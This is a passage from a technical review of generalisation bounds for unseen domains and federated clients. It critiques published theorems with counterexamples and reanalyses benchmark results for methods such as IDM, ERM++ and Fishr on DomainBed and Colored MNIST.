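where S is the full training data. Both expectations are ordinary numbers, so there is nothing random on the left, and the probability can only be 0 or 1. The proof works instead with the random empirical risk and claims that its mean squared distance from the expected average risk is at most M²(I(W;S) + log 3)/(mn).

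That claim is false. A counterexample is a fixed predictor that is always right at half of all hospitals and always wrong at the other half. The predictor doesn't depend on the data, so I(W;S) is zero and the claimed limit is 1.10/(mn). But every example from a hospital has the same loss, so the empirical risk is the fraction of source hospitals where the predictor fails. With independent hospitals, the variance of that fraction is 1/(4m) for every n, which exceeds the claimed limit when each hospital supplies at least five examples. With ten hospitals, 10,000 patients at each and ε = 0.2, the claimed bound on the probability is 0.0003, while the true probability is 0.34.

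The 1/(mn) rate would be correct for mn independent examples, but patients from one hospital have that hospital in common. If the hospitals are independent, we can treat the average loss at each hospital as one observation in [0, M]. The same lemma then gives a valid bound for the random difference:

$$P\{|\hat L(W)-L(W)|\ge\varepsilon\}\le\frac{M^2}{m\varepsilon^2}\big(I(W;S)+\log3\big).$$

The repaired high-probability bound carries over in the same way, with ı(W;S) in place of ı(W;D_s).

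Survey statisticians have long known about this problem. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, credit Kish with introducing in 1965 the "effective sample size", the number of independent examples that would estimate an average as precisely as the grouped data do. For the model with 5% error at 80% of hospitals and 30% at the rest, a single error indicator has variance 0.09, of which 0.01 comes from differences between hospitals. With three hospitals of 100,000 patients each, the empirical risk has variance 0.0033, so the effective sample size is 27 patients, each from an independently chosen hospital.

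### Unseen clients and unseen tasks

Research on federated learning faces the same two levels of sampling, with clients in place of hospitals. *Generalization in Federated Learning* adapts the method of pairing examples and tossing coins to clients. It arranges 2m clients in m pairs, and a coin $V_i$ decides which client in pair i participates. Further coins U decide which examples the participants train on. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected difference between empirical risk and average risk is at most

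$$\sqrt{\frac{2I(W;V\mid\tilde Z,U)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(W;U\mid\tilde Z,V)}{mn}},$$

where $\tilde Z$ contains the examples of all 2m clients. These are conditional mutual informations, which measure how well someone who already has all the candidate data could work out the coin tosses from the model. A coin toss carries at most log 2 nats, so the bound is always finite, even when the weights identify every participant.

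This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ if the total information about participation stays fixed, but that total can grow with $m$. If the model reveals every participant, the total is $m \log 2$ nats, and the first term is 1.18 for any number of clients. The paper notes that it treats the information terms as constants when stating rates because their actual rates of decay are unknown.

Differential privacy could limit the model's information about the clients. With parameter κ, it means that replacing one participant's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\kappa$. For a private algorithm, the federated paper bounds the first term by $\sqrt{2\kappa/m}$. However, dividing by m is justified only if κ covers replacing all the clients at once. If κ covers replacing one client at a time, the model could store a noisy record of each client's type, and its information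 per client would stay the same as m grows. The privacy bound of Filatrella and colleagues is not divided by the number of clients, so it shrinks only if the privacy parameters do.

One result does guarantee improvement with more clients. Suppose each client trains its own model once, the server averages the models, and the loss is a Bregman divergence, such as squared error. If σ is the largest sub-Gaussian parameter of the loss differences between the two clients in a pair, the participation part of the expected gap is at most

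$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(W_i;V_i)},$$

where $W_i$ is the model from pair i and the information is again conditional on the candidate data. Each term is at most 1.18σ, so the whole expression is at most 1.18σ/m even if every local model reveals its client. But this type of loss compares the model's parameters directly with an example, so the two must have the same dimension. That suits estimating a mean but not training a typical image classifier.

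Filatrella and colleagues extend the two levels to a tree of any depth, with one information term for each node. The tumour data have at least three levels: 3 hospitals, 30 slides and 302,436 patches. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the information terms within each level add up to 1 nat. The hospital level then contributes up to 0.82 to the bound, the slide level up to 0.26 and the patch level up to 0.003. Filatrella and colleagues also conclude that the top levels matter most, because they create dependence across large parts of the data.

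In meta-learning, a system trains on several tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. An unseen task is an unseen domain if the system doesn't adapt to it. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, report bounds that fall as $1/\sqrt{mn}$ for m tasks with n examples each. That would mean that more examples per task could make up for having few tasks. Their bound for the full training set is

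$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(W;S)}{mn}}$$

when there is no adaptation, and it fails for the same reason as the tail bound in Theorem 22.

A small example, not from their paper, shows the failure. Suppose there is one source hospital and two candidate models. At each hospital, each model is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability and independently of the other. The developer picks the model with the lower training loss and tosses a coin if they tie. The training loss is 1 only when both models fail, so it averages 1/4, while the average risk is 1/2. The expected gap is therefore 1/4 for any number of patients n. The chosen model has 0.35 nats of information about the training data, so with σ = 1/2 the bound is $0.42/\sqrt n$, which is less than 1/4 once there are three or more patients.

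Wen and colleagues also give a version with a separate information term for each example. Here, that version stays at 0.42 and remains correct. It averages over mn terms, so it shrinks only if the information per example shrinks.

These bounds all concern the expected gap. The federated paper also has a tail bound, which depends logarithmically on δ and shrinks as the number of clients grows if the information shrinks too. This bound covers the average over the models that training could return from the same data, not the single model a developer would use. For a learner that ignores its data, with 101 clients and δ = 0.05, the participation part of the bound is 0.33. The repaired bound gives 0.15 and covers the single model.

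The expected-gap bounds can be accurate when they use the information in a model's losses instead of its weights. The federated paper tested two such bounds on networks that classified handwritten digits (about 170,000 parameters) and small photographs (about a million). The images were sorted by label and cut into blocks, and each client got two blocks, so most clients had only a few kinds of image. Both bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap. But these clients differed only in which labels they had, whereas hospitals can also differ in scanners, stains and patients.

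## A training method built on the bound, and how it performed

Inequality (3) contains two quantities that training can lower, the per-domain information $I(W;D_i)$ and the information about the domain in the representation, $I(R;D)$. A developer can't compute either one during training, so Dong and colleagues penalize measurable differences instead. Their method, inter-domain distribution matching (IDM), adds two penalties to the average training loss, one for differences between the source hospitals' gradients and one for differences between their representations.

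### From information to gradients

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples from every source hospital, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the opposite way. If $G_t$ is the move at step t, then $W_t=W_{t-1}+G_t$. Theorem 9 states that after T steps

$$I(W_T;D_i)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(G_t;D_i\mid W_{t-1}).$$

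The proof works backwards from the last step. The final weights depend only on $W_{T-1}$ and $G_T$, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about hospital i than that pair does. The chain rule splits the pair's information into $I(W_{T-1};D_i)$ and $I(G_T;D_i|W_{T-1})$. Repeating the argument on the first term leads back to the starting weights, which contain no information about the source hospitals, so only the sum of the second terms over all steps remains.

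Each term measures how much the next weight update depends on which hospital is source i, given the current weights. The term is zero if every hospital's data would produce the same update, which is the reason for matching gradients.

The sum can be much larger than the information in the final model. Suppose the first step records a hospital's type in a weight and the second step erases it. The final model then contains no information about the type, but the sum is still 0.69 nats.

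This matters for IDM because it trains without the gradient penalty during a warm-up period, by default the first 1,500 of 5,000 steps. No later term in the sum can be negative, so the bound never falls below the information collected during the warm-up. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, removing the warm-up lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 68.8%, although based on Theorem 9 alone, the penalty should start at once. They suggest that an early penalty stops the network from learning useful patterns.

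The penalty also differs from the terms in the theorem. If all the source hospitals happen to be type A, their gradients agree and the penalty is close to zero, even though type B hospitals would have moved the weights differently. To save time and memory, IDM matches only the gradients of the final classifier, so the encoder, which contains most of the weights, can still learn whatever distinguishes the hospitals.

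### Matching by sorting

Older methods match summary statistics. CORAL, for example, matches the covariances of the representations, and Fishr matches the variances of the gradients. Two distributions can agree on such statistics and still differ. A standard normal distribution and a uniform distribution on $[-\sqrt3,\sqrt3]$ both have mean 0 and variance 1.

Matching whole distributions is difficult because batches are small. Dong and colleagues prove (Theorem 14) that any batch of b points in more than b + 1 dimensions has exactly the same probability density under infinitely many different domains. The proof uses normal distributions that differ only in directions that the points don't reach. For example, the point (1, 0, 0) has the same density under two normal distributions centred at zero with independent coordinates, one with variances 1, 2 and ½ and the other with variances 1, ½ and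 2.

In the larger networks that Dong and colleagues trained, a representation has 2,048 coordinates and the default batch has 32 examples per domain. Averaging over recent batches raises the effective number of examples to at most about 640. They conclude that no method can tell the domains' full distributions apart from so few examples. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that some domains would fit a given batch equally well. Two real hospitals may be easy to tell apart even from a single image, as in the X-ray study.

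Their alternative, per-sample distribution matching (PDM), treats each coordinate separately. It sorts the b values from each source domain and compares the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If $X_i$ is the table of sorted values for domain i, with b rows and K columns, and $\bar X$ is the average of these tables over domains, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{PDM}=\frac{1}{mbK}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|X_i-\bar X\|^2,$$

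where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two hospitals have the values 3, 1, 2 and 2, 4, 3 on one coordinate. Sorting gives 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. Every value is then 0.5 from the average for its rank, and the penalty is 0.25. Pairing the values in their original order would give 0.92.

Theorems 15 and 16 justify the sorting. The estimate of each hospital's distribution is the average of narrow normal curves with variance s², one centred on each of its values. The KL divergence between two hospitals' estimates is at most the average divergence between paired curves. For curves centred at x and y, that divergence is (x − y)²/(2s²). Sorting both lists and pairing the values in order minimises this average.

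However, matching the distribution of each coordinate doesn't guarantee that their joint distribution matches. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They are always equal at type A hospitals and always differ at type B hospitals. Each coordinate has the same distribution at every hospital, so the penalty is almost zero with large batches. But the two coordinates together determine the hospital's type, so $I(R;D)$ is 0.69 nats if the types are equally common. This example is not in Dong and colleagues' paper.

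The full training objective is

$$\hat L(W)+\lambda_G\,\mathrm{PDM}(\text{gradients})+\lambda_R\,\mathrm{PDM}(\text{representations}).$$

Dong and colleagues advise a larger $\lambda_G$ when concept shift is strong and a larger $\lambda_R$ when covariate shift is strong. A developer has to choose both values, along with the length of the warm-up and the rate of averaging over batches. On the largest dataset they used, training took only 5% longer than with ERM.

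### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST tests whether a method can ignore a misleading pattern. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is above 4. A quarter of the labels are flipped, so a model that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training domains, but in only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour therefore averages 85% accuracy in training and gets 10% in the test.

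Dong and colleagues report averages over ten runs. IRM, developed by the benchmark's creators, searches for a classifier that is optimal in every source domain at once. V-REx penalises differences in loss between the source domains.

| Method | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr | 69.6% | 71.2% |
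| IDM | 70.2% | 70.6% |

ERM relied on colour, and its accuracy fell by 72 points in the test domain. IDM's accuracy barely changed and came close to the 71.0% that ERM reached on greyscale versions of the images. The difference between IDM and Fishr was smaller than the variation between runs, which was about one point for each method.

This experiment tests only half of IDM, because Dong and colleagues switched off representation matching. They also chose the settings that maximized the lower of training and test accuracy, so they used results from the test domain to select the model.

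### What the inequality gives on Colored MNIST

Inequality (3) depends on L*, the lowest achievable average risk. If the three colour levels are equally likely, colour agrees with the label in (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 60% of cases, and the digit's shape agrees in 75%. When the two conflict, the relative weights are 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 for the label that shape indicates and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for the one that colour indicates. The best rule therefore always follows shape. Its error rate is 0.25, and no encoder can make L* lower than that.

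With L* = 0.25 and both information terms equal to zero, the right side of inequality (3) is 0.5/(ελ(1 − λ)). Its minimum, at λ = 1/2, is 2/ε. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the relevant values of ε are at most 1, and the bound on the probability is at least 2, which is vacuous. Applying Markov's inequality only once, as in the earlier improvement, gives at least 1/ε, which is also vacuous.

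A model that classifies by shape has a 25% error rate in all three domains, so its true gap is zero. The inequality is therefore vacuous even for the model that IDM is meant to find.

The version of Theorem 11 for representations does better here. If the representation contains only the shape, shape and label together have the same distribution in every domain, so $I(R,Y;D)$ is zero and the theorem correctly gives a risk spread of zero. If the representation contains only the colour, $I(R,Y;D)$ is 0.29 nats and the limit on the risk spread is 0.38, compared with a true value of 0.33 for a model that follows colour. So the failure comes from the label noise in L*.

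### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets and a common procedure for comparing methods. The datasets are Colored MNIST, rotated digits and five sets of real images, including photographs, sketches and pictures from wildlife cameras. Researchers hold out each domain in turn, train on the others and average the results.

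Dong and colleagues compared IDM with ERM and 20 other methods. IDM had the highest average accuracy, 71.2%, compared with 68.7% for ERM. It also ranked in the top six on every dataset, which no other method did.

Most of IDM's lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, where IDM scored 72.0% and ERM 57.8%. That difference accounts for 2.0 points of IDM's lead of about 2.6 points in the seven-dataset average. The following table gives the averages recomputed from Dong and colleagues' figures.

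| Method | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| CORAL | 69.2% | 71.0% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| IDM | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CausIRL-CORAL | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| SelfReg | 69.4% | 71.3% |

Without Colored MNIST, IDM's lead over ERM is 0.6 points, and two other methods score slightly higher than IDM. Nearly all of the gain on Colored MNIST comes from the domain with reversed colours, where IDM scored 68.3% and ERM 28.7%. That domain, one of 31 held-out domains in the benchmark, accounts for 1.9 points of IDM's 2.6-point overall lead over ERM.

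Dong and colleagues also removed parts of IDM to see what each contributes. On Colored MNIST, IDM scored 57.7% without gradient matching, about the same as ERM, but still scored 71.1% without representation matching. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, representation matching mattered more. Accuracy was 68.3% with both, 68.4% without gradient matching and 67.1% without representation matching. These results fit the advice to match gradients under concept shift and representations under covariate shift. They are weaker evidence that a method needs both, because on each dataset one kind of matching provided nearly all of the improvement.

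The evidence for sorting is also weaker than it first appears. Dong and colleagues compare 72.0% for IDM with 70.7% for a method that matches only the mean and variance of the gradients. The 72.0% is their result for the full method, although they describe the comparison as one without representation matching. Without it, IDM scored 71.1%, which reduces the advantage to 0.4 points. On the reversed domain, the two methods scored 67.4% and 66.3%, with uncertainties of 1.6 and 2.9 points.

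Colored MNIST similarly affects the results of a later method. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) matches both gradients and Hessians, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. On five DomainBed datasets, the method averaged 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for Fishr and 69.2% for ERM. Without Colored MNIST, its lead over ERM falls from 2.3 points to 1.0. The paper's theory assumes that the target is a mixture of the source domains. This assumption fails on Colored MNIST when colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in the target domain, because mixing source domains with 80% and 90% agreement can't produce 10%.

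### Choosing the model with target data

In all these comparisons, Dong and colleagues tried 20 settings of each method for each target domain and kept the one that did best on validation images from that domain. Using target data to choose between models breaks the independence that inequality (3) requires.

Their appendix gives no results for IDM with models chosen on source data. They argue that source validation is unsuitable under strong concept shift, and Colored MNIST supports this. On new images from the two training domains, a model that classifies by colour is 85% accurate, while one that classifies by shape is at most 75% accurate. Validating on a held-out training domain doesn't help, because colour still predicts the label at least 80% of the time there. A developer with only these two domains would therefore choose the colour model under either test.

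The published results below show how much the choice of validation data matters. The source-selected figures come from the official DomainBed results, as reproduced in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), and the target-selected figures come from Dong and colleagues. MMD is another method that matches representations.

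| Method | Colored MNIST, selected on source domains | Colored MNIST, selected on target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| MMD | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| IDM | not reported | 72.0% |

With source selection, the four methods score almost the same. A score of 51.5% is roughly what a method would get with 10% on the reversed domain and 72% on each of the others. IRM's advantage over ERM falls from 9.9 points to 0.5. IDM's advantage might disappear in the same way, but we can't tell without source-selected results.

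Dong and colleagues also argue that developers can often label a few target examples, and shouldn't deploy a model without checking it. This is reasonable, but it changes the problem. With 500 independent labelled images from the target, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee with 95% probability that the measured error rates of all 20 candidates are within 8.2 percentage points of their true values. This guarantee requires no meta-distribution or information terms, and is far stronger than any that inequality (3) gives for a real network.

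As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded in 2020, a test on a truly unseen domain has to include the method for choosing a model. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) applies this principle to the selection rule as well as the model. The study developed a rule on some benchmarks, then fixed it before training or testing any model on two further datasets. It chose the settings for each test using only source data, so the target domain influenced neither the rule nor the settings.

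### Do the terms in a bound predict target error?

A bound too loose to give a useful number can still rank models correctly. Dong and colleagues don't test whether theirs does, because they never estimate $I(W;D_i)$ or $I(R;D)$. Their experiments show that the penalties fall during training and that accuracy often improves, which is evidence about the method but not about the bound.

In 2021, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested an older bound more directly in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, training about 12,000 ERM models on three DomainBed datasets. The bound, by Ben-David and co-authors, limits target error to the sum of the source error, a distance between source and target features, and the lowest combined error that one classifier could achieve on both domains.

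Vedantam and colleagues measured how well different quantities ranked the models by target error, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and near 0 for an unrelated one. Error on new source data had a correlation of 0.712. Adding the distance term, as the bound does, lowered the correlation to between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the distance used. Adding the third term as well raised it to between 0.2 and 0.5, but calculating that term requires target labels.

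The bound was worse at ranking models than source error alone. Its distance term was large even for models that did well on the target, because a classifier could still tell source features from target features. The stamp caused the same problem by raising $I(Z;D)$ without affecting any prediction.

The distances did have some predictive value, though. When the researchers fitted the weights of source error and distance separately for each test domain, the correlation rose to as much as 0.77. The bound gives both terms the same weight, so variation in the distance can obscure differences in source error. But fitting better weights requires other models' errors on the target domain, which a developer doesn't have when that domain is unseen.

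The best single predictor, at 0.734, was how uncertain a model's predictions were on unlabelled target images. No theorem in the study explains why. All these figures concern target error rather than the gap, so a model can rank well simply because its source error is low.

### Comparisons with better-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as or better than eight specialised methods. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) later improved ERM further without matching anything across domains. They started from better weights, trained for longer, averaged the weights over the course of training, and retrained on the validation data once they had fixed the length of training. They chose that length and the learning rates with source data only.

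Their five datasets are the ones in DomainBed that contain real images. The table compares their results with Dong and colleagues' figures for IDM, which had the advantage of target selection. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Dataset | IDM | ERM++ with standard starting weights | ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 68.3% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| PACS | 87.6% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| DomainNet | 41.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
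| TerraIncognita | 52.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| VLCS | 78.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Average | 65.7% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

The comparison is uncontrolled because ERM++ could train for up to four times as many steps, and IDM might also benefit from the same changes. But gains over a weak baseline can shrink on a stronger one. MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to those it started with, added 1.7 points to the older version of ERM and only 0.5 to ERM++.

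A network may also have already seen the target domain if its starting weights were trained on a large collection of images from the web. This would break the independence assumption before training on the source domains begins. Teterwak and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for copies of the test images and found near-exact matches for 7.5% to 9% of the images they sampled from OfficeHome, PACS and DomainNet.

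*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this kind of exposure matters by training CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on web images of only one kind, either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings. CLIP then generalised to the other kind only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller set of photographs. So the usual success of models like CLIP across image styles depends heavily on having seen those styles in training.

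A penalty can also reduce the gap without reducing target error. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that specialised methods have a smaller gap than ERM on most problems, but ERM is more accurate on unseen domains. It attributes this to the penalties raising the training loss by more than they reduce the gap. On Colored MNIST, IDM's 16-point drop in training accuracy was worthwhile because colour was so misleading in the test domain. When the patterns a penalty removes are still useful in the target domain, the same drop raises target error.

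More recent tests outside image recognition also favour ERM. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives in two settings, using source data to choose models. No alternative was significantly better than ERM in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant. Bounds that hold for every predictor in a class offer a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat.

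## Bounds that hold for every predictor in a class

An older family of theorems helps explain why ERM does so well. These theorems bound the largest gap that any model in a class could have, rather than measuring how much a trained model depends on its source hospitals. The trained model belongs to the class, so the bound covers it whichever algorithm chose it. The bound therefore avoids terms such as $I(W;D_i)$, which nobody can compute for a large network. But it must also cover the worst model in the class, even if training would never select it.

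The simplest class is a finite list. For one model chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that source risk falls below average risk by $a$ or more to $\exp(-2ma^2)$. For $K$ candidate models, the union bound multiplies this bound by $K$. To keep the shortfall below 0.1 with 95% probability, a developer needs 150 independent hospitals for one model, 496 for the best of 1,000 and 841 for the best of a million. The required number of hospitals grows with the logarithm of $K$, so searching many more models requires relatively few extra hospitals.

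These bounds cover only the training side of the gap. The target side needs a separate argument, because the loss at an individual hospital can be much higher than a bound on the average risk L.

### Blanchard's bound on average risk

The learning bound that Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved in 2011 already had this form. Their classifier receives two inputs, the case to be classified and unlabelled data from that case's domain. For example, when it classifies a new patient's cells, it can use the distribution of all that patient's cells. Training uses no data from the new domain, but the classifier needs a sample of that domain's inputs before it can make predictions.

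The class consists of functions built from kernels, which are measures of similarity. One kernel compares individual inputs, a second summarises each domain's inputs, and a third compares those summaries. A number r limits how large the functions can be. As *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* states the result, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier h in the class satisfies

$$|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le C\left(M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}+r\beta B_1\left[B_2\Lambda\Big(\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{\alpha/2}+\frac{B_3}{\sqrt m}\right]\right).$$

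Here M bounds the loss, β limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ bound the three kernels. Λ and α (with α ≤ 1) describe how smoothly the third kernel responds to a change in a domain's summary. C is an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives a rate of improvement but no numerical guarantee.

Two of the three terms shrink only when m grows. The middle one comes from estimating each domain's input distribution from n examples. Suppose a developer can collect 100,000 examples, with α = 1 and δ = 0.05. Ten hospitals with 10,000 examples each give $1/\sqrt m$ = 0.32 and a middle factor of 0.023. One hospital with all 100,000 examples gives $1/\sqrt m$ = 1 and a middle factor of 0.005. Unless the constants are very unequal, using only one hospital raises the bound far more than the better estimate of its input distribution lowers it.

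A direct calculation agrees with the comparison of the two upper bounds, which can't itself prove that one design is better. For the fixed model with 5% error at four in five hospitals and 30% at the rest, the standard deviation of the measured error is 0.10 with one hospital of 100,000 patients and 0.03 with ten hospitals of 10,000 patients each.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* also concludes from the comparison that keeping the data separated by domain is better than pooling them. The comparison doesn't show this, because the bound for m = 1 describes data from a single hospital, and pooled data from ten hospitals still contain the variation among all ten.

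### Rademacher complexity

A neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so counting candidates doesn't work. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can match random noise. Give each of N examples a random sign $\xi_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is

$$\mathrm{Rad}=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sup_w\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\Big],$$

where the supremum picks the model whose losses best match the signs, high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1.

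Suppose a class contains two models and there are two patches of tissue, the first with tumour and the second without. One model always predicts "tumour" and is wrong only on the second patch, while the other always predicts "no tumour" and is wrong only on the first.

| Signs | Always "tumour" | Always "no tumour" | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| +, − | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| −, + | ½ | −½ | ½ |
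| −, − | −½ | −½ | −½ |

The last column averages 1/4, which is the complexity. For 100 patches it falls to 0.04, because two fixed models can't match a long random pattern. A class with one model has complexity zero, since the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of errors has complexity 1/2 for any number of examples. For a finite class of K models with losses between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most $\sqrt{\log K/(2N)}$.

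### Separate terms for patients and hospitals

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, apply this idea at both levels of sampling. Let $\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{ex}}$ be the expected complexity on the mn training examples. Let $\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}$ be the same quantity with each hospital's risk in place of an example's loss:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_w\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i L_{D_i}(w)\Big].$$

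For independent source domains and a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_w\big(L(w)-\hat L(w)\big)\Big]\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{ex}}+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}.$$

The proof splits the gap at the source risk, into $L-L_s$ and $L_s-\hat L$. For the first part, it introduces a second set of m hospitals drawn in the same way. The average risk L(w) is the expected mean loss over this second set, so the expected largest value of $L-L_s$ is at most the expected largest difference between the two sets' mean losses. Swapping a hospital in one set with its counterpart in the other reverses the sign of the difference between their losses but leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the proof can multiply each difference by a random sign. Treating the two sets separately then gives $\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}$ twice. The same argument, applied to patients within hospitals,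 gives the other term.

Unlike the proof of Theorem 8 in Dong and colleagues, this proof keeps the absolute value outside the average, so deviations at different hospitals can cancel. For common classes, the two terms fall as $1/\sqrt{mn}$ and $1/\sqrt m$. Gouk and colleagues state the theorem only for covariate shift, but the proof doesn't use that assumption, so it also holds under concept shift.

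We can check the numbers with the two constant models. Suppose half of all hospitals have a tumour rate of 40% and half have 60%, and ten hospitals supply 1,000 patches each. The example term is 0.008 and the domain term is 0.049, for a total of 0.057. The true expected value of the worst gap is about 0.026. With a thousand times as many patches per hospital, the example term almost disappears but the domain term is still 0.049.

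The theorem also applies to the coin-tossing learner from earlier, whose model contains no information about any single source hospital. For any set of source hospitals, the learner's class includes one model with low loss on that set and another with high loss. The domain complexity is therefore 0.1 for every m, and the domain term is 0.2. The bound is right not to shrink as m grows, because this learner can have a gap of 0.1 with any number of hospitals.

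### A confidence term that shrinks too fast

The theorem also has a version for a single draw of the data, with complexities that a developer can calculate. It replaces $\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}$ with the complexity on sets that contain one example from each hospital. In the 2024 revision of the paper, the version states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w,

$$L(w)\le\hat L(w)+2\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(S)+\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(S^j)+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2mn}},$$

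where S is the full training set and $S^j$ contains the j-th example from every hospital.

The counterexample to the tail bound in Theorem 22 of Dong and colleagues also shows that the last term here is wrong. If the class contains only that fixed predictor, which is always right at half of all hospitals and always wrong at the rest, both complexities are zero and the average risk is 0.5. With ten hospitals, 10,000 patches at each and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.023, so the training error should be at least 0.477 in 95% of draws, but it is 0.4 or lower in 38% of them.

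As in Theorem 22, the mistake is to treat patients from one hospital as independent. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent quantities deviates from its mean, given how much each quantity can change it. Gouk and colleagues apply the inequality to patients, each of whom can change the average loss by at most 1/(mn). They should apply it to hospitals, each of which can change the average loss by up to 1/m. Replacing mn with m in the last term corrects the bound. The 2024 revision includes neither the counterexample nor this correction.

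At δ = 0.05, it takes 5,118 hospitals to bring the repaired term down to 0.1, mostly because the complexities are estimated from data. If a mathematical limit on the expected complexities is available, a single use of McDiarmid's inequality is enough, the term becomes $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, and 150 hospitals suffice. Using single examples to stand in for hospitals also loosens the bound, raising the domain term from 0.049 to 0.246 for the two constant models and ten hospitals.

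### Why unseen domains favour simpler models

Only the example term matters for new patients from the training hospitals, but the domain term also matters for new hospitals. Both terms grow with the flexibility of the class. Gouk and colleagues conclude that a model for unseen domains should be simpler than one for familiar domains, and they recommend strong regularisation when a developer knows nothing more about how the domains differ.

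If 100 yes-or-no settings specify each model in a class, and there are ten training hospitals with 10,000 patients each, the finite-class limit on the example term is 0.037. The limit on the domain term is 3.7, which is vacuous. A class can therefore be small enough for a useful bound at the training hospitals but far too large for one at other hospitals.

An upper bound can rise with complexity when the actual gap doesn't, which weakens the argument. Modern networks can usually fit random labels on their training data. For such a class, each empirical complexity is 1/2 and each of the two terms is 1, so the bound is vacuous even before the confidence term is added. It can't be used to tell a network that generalises well to new hospitals from one that doesn't. The recommendation to simplify is plausible as a rule for choosing regularisation, but for large networks the theorem provides little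 support for it.

### How much another method could gain over ERM

The same inequality implies that ERM's expected excess risk over the best model in the class, $w^*$, is also at most $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{ex}}+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{dom}}$. This follows because ERM's training loss is no higher than that of $w^*$, and the expected training loss of $w^*$ equals its average risk.

To find out whether another method could do much better, Gouk and colleagues seek a lower bound on the minimax excess risk, the smallest excess risk that any learning method can guarantee on the hardest problem. In their hard problem, each hospital's data consists of one patient type repeated n times. The extra copies add no information, so the learner effectively has m examples, one per hospital, and the classical lower bounds for learning from m examples apply.

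Suppose the complexity of the class's predictions, coded as +1 and −1, is $c/\sqrt N$ on N examples. When n is large, ERM's excess risk is at most about $c/\sqrt m$, and this argument shows that no method can guarantee less than about $0.10c/\sqrt m$. (The paper's Theorem 4 gives a slightly larger lower bound, but its proof drops a factor of one half when it rewrites the error rate.) Both bounds fall as $1/\sqrt m$, and the paper concludes from this that no method can substantially outperform ERM.

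The conclusion is about rates, and the constants still allow large differences between methods. A tenfold difference in excess risk corresponds to a more than 90-fold difference in the number of hospitals, so the two limits would allow a method that needs 10 hospitals where ERM needs 900. The lower limit also comes from hospitals where all patients are identical, and it does not show how much a method can gain on a problem with known structure, such as the stain colours in the tumour data.

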